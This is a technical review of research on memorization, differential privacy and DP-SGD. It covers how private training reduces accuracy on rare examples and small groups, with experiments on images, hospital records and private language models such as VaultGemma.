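Differential privacy limits the effect of each record, so a private learner needs several similar records before it can rely on their label. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, studied how this affects learning from data with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, whose labels are independent. By their Lemma 1, when delta is small and there are two equally likely labels, a private learner is wrong more than a sixth of the time on any subpopulation with fewer than about 0.69/epsilon examples. This covers subpopulations with up to five examples at an epsilon of 0.1, but none that appear in the data at an epsilon of 1.

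A separate theorem covers epsilon up to 1.11, but only for learners that make no mistakes on subpopulations seen more than once. For some long-tailed data, such a learner has an overall error below 2.5 percent, while its error on the rare group is at least 50 percentage points higher.

The paper's worked example shows how low average error can hide this. The learner flips each training label with probability 0.475, which gives an epsilon of 0.1, then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. Eight common subpopulations make up 80 percent of the data, and 100,000 rare ones share the rest. With 100,000 training records and two equally likely labels, the learner makes almost no mistakes on the common subpopulations, because thousands of votes cancel out the flips. It is wrong about half the time on the rare ones, but its overall error is only about 10 percent.

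Privacy causes only part of this gap. About 82 percent of the rare subpopulations never appear in the training set, so a learner that took the same vote without flipping any labels would still be wrong on about 41 percent of rare cases and 8 percent of all cases. Privacy adds about 9 percentage points to the error on rare cases and 2 to the overall error. Sanyal and colleagues measure unfairness as the error on the rare group minus the overall error, so their measure also includes mistakes on subpopulations that no training method could have learned.

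Much stricter privacy narrows the accuracy gap between common and rare cases by making the learner fail on common cases too. So if a private learner has high average accuracy, its errors must be concentrated in the rare cases.

A group's size only partly determines how much accuracy it loses under private training. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into subpopulations in two ways that produced similar group sizes. Private training greatly reduced accuracy on the small groups in one division but not in the other. This may be because common patterns predict the answers for some small groups.

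Failing to learn a rare example can also affect inputs that combine it with something else. In the image-adding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, strong weight decay left one network's training loss below 0.03 but raised its test loss on new combinations of once-seen characters from 0.18 to 2.87. A developer who looked only at the training loss would have missed most of the damage. Zhou and colleagues' theory also shows that learning from single examples is risky when labels are noisy, because the error can grow with the number of once-seen features in a combination. They warn that memorizing mislabelled rare features can be harmful, since a model may carry one labelling error into many new cases.

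### When a model can do without memorization

The results above depend on rare groups having very few examples, and extra examples quickly reduce how much a model must store. In the cluster task, if two members of a cluster differ on a feature, that feature is not fixed. In a cluster with 600 fixed features, only about 18 of the 9,400 irrelevant features will match across ten members by chance. Feldman and colleagues proved that the storage this task requires falls roughly as d/2²ᵐ, where m is the number of examples from the cluster. For clusters in which every feature carries a little information, it falls only as d/m. With five examples, these formulas give about d/1,000 and d/5.

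Learning without memorization may take far more than five examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples when training blocked memorization. The effect on larger classes was mixed. The private voting learner would need about 1,100 examples of a subpopulation to reduce its error on that subpopulation to 5 percent.

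Many known safety rules could meet this condition. The paraquat rule appears in a government manual and a manufacturer's booklet, so a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen it several times. Developers can also write more examples of any rule they know about, but not of a hazard that appears in one report and that nobody has noticed.

A model may also work out the exception from other data, in which case the assumption that labels are independent or facts arbitrary would not hold. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic, because a model can learn its rules. General chemistry and biology could likewise explain the aluminium and paraquat rules. This helps only if the model has learned the mechanism and uses it instead of the more common answer. Public pretraining could teach the mechanism before private training begins.

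Exact numbers can rarely be worked out from a mechanism. Physiology may explain why insulin helps a poisoned heart, for example, without giving the dose. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that learning a rule cannot replace storing the arbitrary facts it applies to. In their theory, rules and facts compete for the same limited storage, so teaching a small model more rules could leave less room for doses.

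Feldman's theorem also assumes that useful singletons and outliers look alike. This assumption no longer holds if the learner knows how common each subpopulation is. The learner could then skip the outliers, but it would still have to learn the useful singletons. Health statistics provide such frequencies for some diseases and poisonings. For safety, the frequencies could even be misleading, because a learner that minimizes average error would use them to discard the rarest cases, however dangerous.

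*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that private training must increase error. It studies a two-layer network in which the first layer stays random and training adjusts only the second. The result requires the number of examples to be well above d but well below d¹·⁵, where d is the number of input features. The number of parameters must also grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 features and 100,000 examples would require about 10 billion parameters. Under these conditions, the difference in average error between private and ordinary training shrinks towards zero as the numbers of features, examples and parameters grow, even with strict privacy.

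Bombari and Mondelli attribute this to a surplus of data. Ordinary training reaches a plateau after about d examples, where more data barely helps, and the remaining examples can offset the noise that privacy adds. Long-tailed data may have no such plateau, because new examples keep introducing subpopulations the model has not seen. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) models atypical examples as not fitting the feature shared by their class. A network can recognize these examples only by memorizing their peculiar details, so they are highly sensitive to private training.

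Bombari and Mondelli's result is also about average error. Squared error could rise by 0.001 on average and by 10 on a group that makes up one input in 10,000. For a true singleton such as the lone paraquat record, the privacy guarantee still limits what a model can learn, however many parameters it has.

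## Measuring which memorized examples help a trained network

Feldman's theory predicts that some memorized examples will each be the main reason a network gets particular new inputs right. Feldman and Zhang were the first to test this directly, in 2020, on three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

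### Estimating thousands of scores at once

Retraining without each example in turn is impractical. For a set of 50,000 examples, estimating every memorization score this way with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 percent of the images, so every run contributed to the score of every image, whether the image was included or left out. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

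About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 models were trained on any given training image, and about 1,200 were not. The image's memorization score is the difference between the two groups in how often they predict its label, and its influence on a test image is the difference in their accuracy on that test image. If 80 percent of the models trained on an oddly angled bee correctly classify a similar bee in the test set, and 50 percent of the others do, the influence is 0.3. The paper's error bound implies that a typical score is off by at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.05 with 2,000.

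These scores come from runs that each train on 70 percent of the full set. If an image has one close relative in the full set, about 30 percent of the runs will lack that relative, and the image will be a singleton in those runs. The estimates can therefore be higher than true leave-one-out scores.

ImageNet has about 64 billion pairs of one training and one test image, so some pairs will show a high influence by chance. Feldman and Zhang kept only pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. To check these thresholds, they selected pairs from CIFAR-100 twice, using separate groups of 2,000 models. The two lists had 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 percent of each appeared in the other. Other network designs gave similar results.

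Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it failed to measure memorization properly. Only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so images left out of a subset still influenced the network.

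### The value of memorized images

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by about 2.6. This comparison understates how much more useful the memorized images are, because the random set would contain about a third of them. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, memorization mattered much less.

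The high-influence pairs test the theory more closely, because they link individual training images to the answers they change.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

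Feldman and Zhang then removed every CIFAR-100 training image that appeared in a high-influence pair, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and trained 100 new models. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, and the 888 images accounted for nearly all of that loss. The removed images had helped the models classify similar test images and almost nothing else, as the theory assumes. But Feldman and Zhang had picked them for their effect on this test set. Removing the same images would probably lower accuracy less on a new test set, which would contain lookalikes of other memorized images instead.

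At least 94 percent of the 18,099 memorized CIFAR-100 images had no high-influence pair, but they may still help with inputs that the test set lacks. A subpopulation that makes up one image in 50,000 has only about an 18 percent chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000. For an ImageNet subpopulation with one expected training image, the chance is about 4 percent. The experiment therefore cannot show how many of the other memorized images would help with future inputs and how many are outliers or errors. Similarly, a medical test set with no paraquat patients would show no benefit from memorizing the only paraquat record.

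### Limits of the image experiments

The strongest pairs partly reflect how people collected the data. Where influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. A model in use would rarely receive an input so close to a training image. More than 80 percent of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those looked clearly alike but did not come from the same set of photographs.

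The images with memorization scores near 1 were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples. *Captured by Captions* (2025) found a similar mix in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Deliberately mis-captioned images averaged 0.586 on the paper's own memorization measure, compared with 0.440 for clean ones. Discarding the highest-scoring images would remove many errors, but also many images that help the network.

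Feldman and Zhang also removed examples from the data, whereas regularization and similar methods leave the examples in and change how the model learns from them. Those methods could affect accuracy differently, so they need their own experiments.

These image experiments differ most from safety instructions in their labels. Memorizing an odd photograph of a bee helps a network classify another odd photograph of a bee, and few similar images have a different label. The paraquat record, however, resembles thousands of poisoning records that contain the opposite instruction. A model has to learn the exception and apply it only to paraquat, which these experiments did not test.

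### Leave-one-out measurements on text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the estimator to news, web pages and Wikipedia in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each source, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, and scored each model by the share of next tokens it predicted correctly.

The strongest pairs were again near-copies, such as the same article at two web addresses. Weaker pairs often reported the same event. Training on one report of a turkey recall over salmonella improved accuracy on another site's report of the recall by 3.6 percentage points. Influence generally rose with memorization score up to about 0.4, then dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the most memorized documents were low-quality text with nothing useful to learn from. They also note that a useful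 document will show no influence if the test set contains nothing related to it.

Leave-one-out scores can miss knowledge that several documents share. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers appeared once, and others in five versions that differed by a word or so. Including a record in training changed the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.41 for the unique answers and 0.50 for the repeated ones. Yet the models' answers matched the training text about five times as closely for the repeated ones. If five documents state the paraquat rule, each could have a low score even though the model would lose the rule if all five were removed.

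Removing a whole group of documents gets around this problem, if researchers can find the group. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained language models over short stretches of early training in which the models had first learned certain facts. Replacing every document in a stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", lowered the models' accuracy on those facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing documents that mentioned either half stopped the learning entirely, but changed 17 to 44 percent of the text.

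Most of these studies use few models because training each one is expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of memorized documents became stable only with about 100 models or more. *TRAP* (2026) uses two, each trained on a different half of the data, so every example is in only one model's training set. The difference between the two models is correct on average but noisy for any single example, so it is a poor way to decide whether to keep one unusual record.

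### What survives a single exposure

The image classifiers were trained on each image many times, and Zhang and colleagues trained their language models for 60 passes through the documents. Developers of large language models often make only one pass through the training text, so a rare document may have a single chance to affect the model.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of inserting one short passage early in training. They trained 32 small language models from scratch, in groups that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, some models received a passage about a real musician, some a similar passage about an invented one, and others random characters or no insertion. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen either musician passage gave its words about 4 percent more probability than those that had not, in all eight repetitions. By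 the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

The evidence of forgetting is good for the invented musician, because the final test could have detected an effect smaller than the original one. For the real musician, the test was too imprecise to detect the original effect even if all of it had remained. The passages also appeared very early in training, when a model is changing quickly.

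Timing also affects memorization in larger models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with 1 to 256 copies of each text. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, and it had memorized more of those inserted only in the last quarter than of those spread throughout. The same number of copies led to less memorization when the training set was larger.

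Wei and colleagues also inserted benchmark questions with their answers. On three benchmarks, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions but produced little or no gain on other questions from the same benchmark. This is weak evidence against Feldman's theory, because two questions from one benchmark need not belong to the same subpopulation. A stricter test used WinoGrande, a benchmark about what words in a sentence refer to. Models trained on its questions in one format did worse on those questions in another format than on questions they had never seen. A safety rule learned in one wording might similarly fail to help when a user asks about it differently.

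Attempts to detect training documents also suggest that most leave little trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to support one of the strongest known attacks. Given one document from a model's training data and one from outside it, the attack picked out the training document less than 70 percent of the time when the model had trained on its data once, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For one small model, the rate rose from 62 to 74 percent when it trained twice on half as much text. These are averages over ordinary documents, so a few unusual ones could still leave a strong trace.

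A trained model can still reproduce some rare texts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of passages that Pythia, a family of open language models, could reproduce word for word. The 32 "recollected" passages appeared at most five times in the training data, while the 32 "recited" passages appeared more often. Two control groups contained passages that appeared about as often as these but that the finished model could not reproduce.

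Eichin and colleagues simulated training steps at saved points in the model's history and measured whether each step changed the weights in a direction that helped or hurt the model on a passage. A score of 1 means the ideal direction, and 0 means no effect. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a training step on the passage itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. Steps on other text tended to undo what the model had learned of the recited passages, so it needed repetition to retain them. On average, steps on other text had close to zero effect on recollected passages.

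Eichin and colleagues chose their recollected passages because the finished model still remembered them, so their result does not necessarily conflict with Speck and Shepard's. The model had not memorized the rare control passages, yet they suffered equally little interference from other text, so low interference alone cannot explain which rare texts a model remembers. The samples are small, and the study covers only verbatim memorization. Some apparent cases of learning from one exposure may not be memorization. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, they are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and passages with repeated parts to reduce this problem.

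### Common patterns and rare inputs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, examined how OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, uses familiar text when it solves problems step by step. They made problems less familiar, for example by replacing whole numbers with decimals or writing them in binary. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.0 to 25.6 percent. Some of that drop may come from harder arithmetic, since binary sums would be difficult even for a model that did not rely on familiar patterns.

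For each token in an answer, Li and colleagues took the model's 20 most likely choices and checked whether it gave higher probabilities to those that were most common in similar contexts in its training text. They call a strong match memorization. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on the altered problems. In one counting problem, the model incorrectly wrote that a word was "appearing 5" times, a common phrase in its training text.

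On ordinary mathematics problems, the words just before a mistake were the strongest source of this effect for up to 67 percent of wrong tokens. The figure fell to 47 percent on the altered ones. The scores are correlations. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the common phrases, so they could not show that those phrases caused the mistakes.

Their "memorization" means following wording that appears many times, which is almost the reverse of label memorization. The result therefore fits the concern that a model that hasn't stored the paraquat exception will fall back on the far more common instruction to give oxygen. It is not evidence that storing rare correct cases harms reasoning.

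## Experiments with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single record, and developers can calculate the limit before training. In experiments, models trained with differential privacy are often less accurate on groups of hundreds of similar examples, even though the privacy guarantee does not require this loss. Part of the loss therefore comes from the training method, and better methods have recovered some of the accuracy.

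### One step of DP-SGD

A network learns in small steps. At each step, training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers (one per weight) that shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on the batch. DP-SGD alters this step so that no single example can have much effect:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are.
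3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose C and σ are both 1. The paraquat record adds a vector of length at most 1 to the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the record's effect is no larger than a typical random fluctuation. If the batch also contains 100 ketoacidosis records whose vectors all point in one direction, together they can add a vector of length 100, and the noise in that direction is still about 1.

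Training for many steps helps the lone record only a little. With 60,000 examples, batches of 256 and 60 passes through the data, there are about 14,000 steps. The paraquat record takes part in about 60 of them, so its pushes add up to at most 60. Every step adds noise, but the noise is random and partly cancels, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about 119. The pushes from a group of 500 similar records could add up to 30,000. The totals for the records assume that a record always pushes in the same direction, but this is only roughly true, because gradients change as the model learns.

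Clipping also tends to shorten the gradients of rare examples more, because models are wrong about rare examples more often and a gradient is usually long when the model is badly wrong. Clipping to a length of 1 shortens a gradient of length 12 by eleven-twelfths but leaves a gradient of length 0.9 unchanged.

### What the guarantee rules out

Feldman's Theorem 4.8 turns the privacy guarantee into a ceiling on learning from singletons:

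probability that a private model gives a singleton's recorded label ≤ e^epsilon × q + delta

As in the corollary on capped memorization, q is the probability of the most likely label given the rest of the data. The probability on the left is an average over the singleton's possible labels. With ten equally likely labels, an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, the ceiling is 2.72 × 0.1, or about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In Feldman's Zipf example, this ceiling adds at least 5.8 percentage points to the best achievable error, while ignoring the singletons adds about 7.

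The theorem needs only a weak form of privacy. It applies even if the developer protects just the labels, keeps the model secret and releases a single answer.

The ceiling rises quickly with epsilon. It passes 100 percent at an epsilon of about 2.3 with ten equally likely labels, and about 0.7 with two. Above those values, the theorem imposes no limit. The definition of differential privacy still sets a floor on the error, because adding the record can reduce the probability of a wrong answer by at most a factor of e^epsilon. With ten labels, at least 4.5 percent of models must get the singleton wrong at an epsilon of 3, but only 0.03 percent must at an epsilon of 8. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) puts typical values in practice between 1 and 10, so many private models are trained at values where the guarantee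 allows them to learn almost any singleton.

The ceiling rises further when there are several similar examples, because m × epsilon replaces epsilon for a subpopulation with m examples. At an epsilon of 1, the ceiling for ten labels disappears once there are three examples. The privacy guarantee therefore does not make it unavoidable for a private model to fail on a class with 500 examples.

### Small classes lose more accuracy

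Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, produced that failure with the MNIST digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97 percent of new 8s and 99 percent of new 2s correctly. A network trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 6.23 classified 77 percent of the 8s and 98 percent of the 2s correctly.

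DP-SGD had this effect only when it used both clipping and noise. With either one alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93 percent. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that unclipped gradients from the 8s are large enough to overcome the noise, but that clipped ones are not, because a batch of 256 contains only two or three 8s. Training for longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap. When the researchers left only 50 images of the digit in the training data, the private network could not learn it at any epsilon below 10.

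*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis. In its model, adding atypical examples to the training set does not improve accuracy under DP-SGD, and the error due to privacy grows with the number of training steps.

Two later groups repeated the MNIST experiment with their own networks: Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, and Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*. In all three experiments, the 8s made up about 1 percent of the training images.

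| Experiment | Epsilon | 8s, ordinary training | 8s, private training | 2s, ordinary training | 2s, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 6.23 | 97% | 77% | 99% | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues | 6.55 | 92.9% | 24.9% | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| Esipova and colleagues | 5.90 | 84.3% | 26.3% | 98.0% | 89.0% |

Performance fell far more on the rare digit than on the common one every time, but the drop on the rare digit ranged from 20 to 68 percentage points at nearly the same epsilon. A developer therefore cannot use epsilon to predict how much performance will be lost to privacy.

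Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw the same tendency on harder tasks. They trained two networks, one with differential privacy and one without, to sort 60,000 nature photographs into eight classes of plants and animals, which ranged in size from 1,119 to 20,574 images. The private network nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on most of the small ones. Both networks classified reptiles well, even though that class had relatively few images.

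Their language experiment shows how average accuracy can hide the loss. They trained small models to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private and ordinary models had almost the same overall accuracy, about 18 percent, but the private models used a smaller vocabulary and favoured very common words. The private models were less accurate than the ordinary ones for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. This barely affected the average because common words account for most correct predictions.

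### Gradients matter more than group size

Private training can reduce accuracy more for the larger group. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict income from two sets of census records, Adult and Dutch. In Adult, men outnumbered women by about two to one, yet private training reduced accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for men and 2.8 for women. In Dutch, the groups were almost equal in size, and men lost 15.3 points while women lost 4.7. Without private training, accuracy was higher for men than for women on Dutch but lower for men on Adult, so neither group size nor prior accuracy explains why men lost more on both.

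In every case, the group that lost more had longer gradients. Xu and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two causes of error in a group's average gradient during one step, using a slightly different kind of noise:

error for a group ≤ C/(epsilon × b) + average of max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)

Here b is the number of examples from the group in the batch. The first term comes from noise and is larger for small groups. In the MNIST experiment, a batch contains about 12 times as many 2s as 8s, so this term is about 12 times larger for the 8s. The second term comes from clipping and depends on how far the group's gradients exceed C. A large group can have long gradients if its cases are hard for the model, as the men's records apparently were.

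Esipova and colleagues trace most of the gap to the way clipping changes the direction of the batch's total gradient. Suppose 100 common examples each push the weights east with a gradient of length 1, and one rare example pushes north with a gradient of length 50. Their sum points about 27 degrees north of east. If each gradient is clipped to a length of 1, the sum points less than 1 degree north of east, and the model almost stops learning the rare case.

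To test this, Esipova and colleagues trained networks without noise and applied only one kind of clipping error to each. Accuracy on the rare 8s was 93.5 percent when clipping changed only the length of the total gradient, but 84.1 percent when it changed only the direction. The change of direction lowered accuracy on the common 2s by only about 2 points.

They then modified an existing remedy called global scaling. The modified version divides every gradient in the batch by the same number, which preserves the direction of their total, and clips only the few gradients that are still too long. On MNIST at the same epsilon, this raised accuracy from 26.3 to 65.5 percent on the 8s and from 89.0 to 92.0 percent on the 2s. On celebrity photographs, it raised accuracy for the less common faces with eyeglasses from 74.0 to 84.5 percent, compared with 89.7 percent without privacy.

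Most of the harm to these groups was therefore avoidable. But scaling also shortens the gradients, which makes them weaker relative to the noise. In the example with 101 gradients, dividing every gradient by 50 leaves a push of 2 to the east and 1 to the north, with noise of about 1 in both directions. Esipova and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because random noise tends to cancel over many steps, while a consistent error in direction does not. They are right for a group with hundreds of examples. But a singleton still adds a vector of length at most C, as the privacy guarantee requires, so global scaling cannot help the lone paraquat record the way it helped the 8s.

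Xu and colleagues instead propose giving groups with large gradients a larger clipping limit. They scale the noise to the largest limit, so every group gets at least the promised privacy, and groups with smaller limits get more. The developer has to know which group each record belongs to, so the method can't be applied to subpopulations that nobody has noticed.

### Hospital records

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) tested differentially private training on medical predictions, using records of 21,877 intensive care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. The main measure was AUROC (AUC for short), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

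| Task | Model | No privacy | Very weak privacy | Strong privacy (epsilon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 (2.65) |
| Stay longer than three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Need for a drug to raise blood pressure | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 (0.94) |
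| 14 findings on chest X-rays (average) | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 (0.84) |

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that differential privacy worsens predictions more when the tail is larger, by which they mean when the outcome is rarer. Death is much rarer than a long stay, and predictions of death worsened more. A tail in this sense is closer to class imbalance than to a long tail of singletons, since hundreds or thousands of patients may share the rare outcome.

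In the "very weak privacy" column, the epsilons run from about 160,000 to 60 million, far too high to limit learning from any record in practice. Yet the X-ray network already performed at chance at an epsilon of 174,000, so the clipping, the noise or the network's design must have prevented it from learning, not the privacy guarantee. Under strong privacy, the network's best AUC on any of the 14 findings was 0.54. Because every finding was near chance, the experiment cannot show whether the rarest ones would have lost more in a private model that worked.

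Standard fairness measures also did not detect any harm. Private training had little effect on the gaps between white and Black intensive-care patients in AUROC and in three measures based on the rates of positive and correct predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the overall loss of accuracy, because a model that predicts badly for everyone can have small gaps between groups.

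They therefore approximated the influence of each group of training patients, meaning how much the group changed the model's loss on each test patient. The most helpful training group for Black test patients changed from Black patients under ordinary training to white patients under strong privacy. The average helpful influence of Black training patients on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12. Patients who had died were the most helpful group for predicting death without privacy, but their average influence fell from 2.28 to 0.04 under strong privacy.

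This evidence is only suggestive. The spread across test patients was much larger than the averages. For example, the average of 0.44 had a standard deviation of 2.19. The averages also rank the groups differently from the paper's list of most helpful groups. Under strong privacy, white training patients had a negative average influence on Black test patients, which means they did more harm than good. The approximation works only for logistic regression, so nobody knows whether the neural networks shifted in the same way.

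Suriyakumar and colleagues reject giving unusual patients less privacy in exchange for better predictions. They argue that many of these patients belong to groups that medicine has treated badly, and that it would be unethical to make them choose between worse care and a leak of information such as a past abortion. They would rather let hospitals and researchers use full data without differential privacy and hold companies to a stricter standard. This conflicts with Feldman's suggestion that some groups could have weaker protection if the gain in accuracy justified it.

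### The dispute over public pretraining

Berrada and colleagues got far better results on medical images. They first trained a network without privacy on 14 million public photographs of everyday things, then continued training it with DP-SGD on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images).

| Training | CheXpert AUC | MIMIC-CXR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained network, no privacy | 0.900 | 0.811 |
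| Epsilon 8 | 0.892 | 0.795 |
| Epsilon 1 | 0.863 | 0.764 |

The best published models without privacy scored higher still, at 0.930 and 0.840.

Public pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Suriyakumar and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on public photographs. Berrada and colleagues credit four changes, the most important of which was keeping signals flowing well through a network without batch normalization, a common component that mixes information between the examples in a batch and so does not work with DP-SGD. They also used much larger batches, tuned the noise carefully and averaged the weights during training.

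Berrada and colleagues compared subgroups of patients by age, sex and race, averaging over 20 training runs. Private models did not have consistently larger gaps between subgroups than ordinary ones. Results for small subgroups varied more, but the average difference was close to zero. They caution that a subgroup may need some minimum size for this to hold.

Critics object that such successes may depend on pretraining data that resemble the test data. A network that has seen millions of public photographs of dogs needs to learn little from private ones. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, warn that overlap between the public and private data would inflate a model's performance and undermine the privacy guarantee. They cite, among others, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale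 Public Pretraining*, a position paper by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini.

Berrada and colleagues concede that earlier work had succeeded only when the pretraining data and the private data were very similar. The same doubt applies to one of their own results. Their private model classified 88.5 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, only 1.4 points below the non-private version, but it had been pretrained on 4 billion images from public web pages, which may resemble those in ImageNet. Their X-ray results are better evidence that the method works on dissimilar data, since photographs of everyday objects contain little radiology.

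The X-ray results answer the objection for average accuracy on a small set of findings. Berrada and colleagues do not break accuracy down by how rare a finding is, and with hundreds of thousands of images and at most 14 findings, even an uncommon finding may have many examples. Pretraining gives the network general skills, such as detecting edges and textures, so it has less to learn from each private record, but it does not supply an arbitrary fact that exists only in one private record.

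A model can learn rare facts that are already public through pretraining on public text, but differential privacy then does not protect the documents that contain them. In one test, Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model with DP-SGD did not significantly damage what it already knew. A developer could therefore train a model on public text containing known safety rules first, then fine-tune it on private records with DP-SGD.

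### Private language models

Developers can now train whole language models with differential privacy at a useful scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, trained with an epsilon of 2. At the time, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Memorization tests detected no exact or approximate copies of training text. The paper acknowledges that private models are still less capable than ordinary ones.

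Ramesh and colleagues measured how this affects factual accuracy. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another language model to check what share of the claims the real articles supported.

| Model | Private training | AI topics | Science topics | Random topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
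| Gemma 3, 1 billion | No | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | No | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | No | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL on the science topics, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on the science articles and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, before they were written. VaultGemma also did worse than both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 on every kind of topic, although this comparison is not perfectly controlled, since Gemma 3 used different training data and Gemma 2 is twice VaultGemma's size.

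Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with public training data that ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent to be in that data. Before fine-tuning, the checker found support for 32.9 percent of the model's claims on the AI topics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 percent. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8 percent at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6 percent at an epsilon of 8, which erased the gain. On science topics, where GPT-J already had some background knowledge, private fine-tuning kept more than a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

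The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, so five graduate students also rated claims from 30 articles. For the better articles, they found that the source supported 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the claims made by the private model, which had an epsilon of 16.

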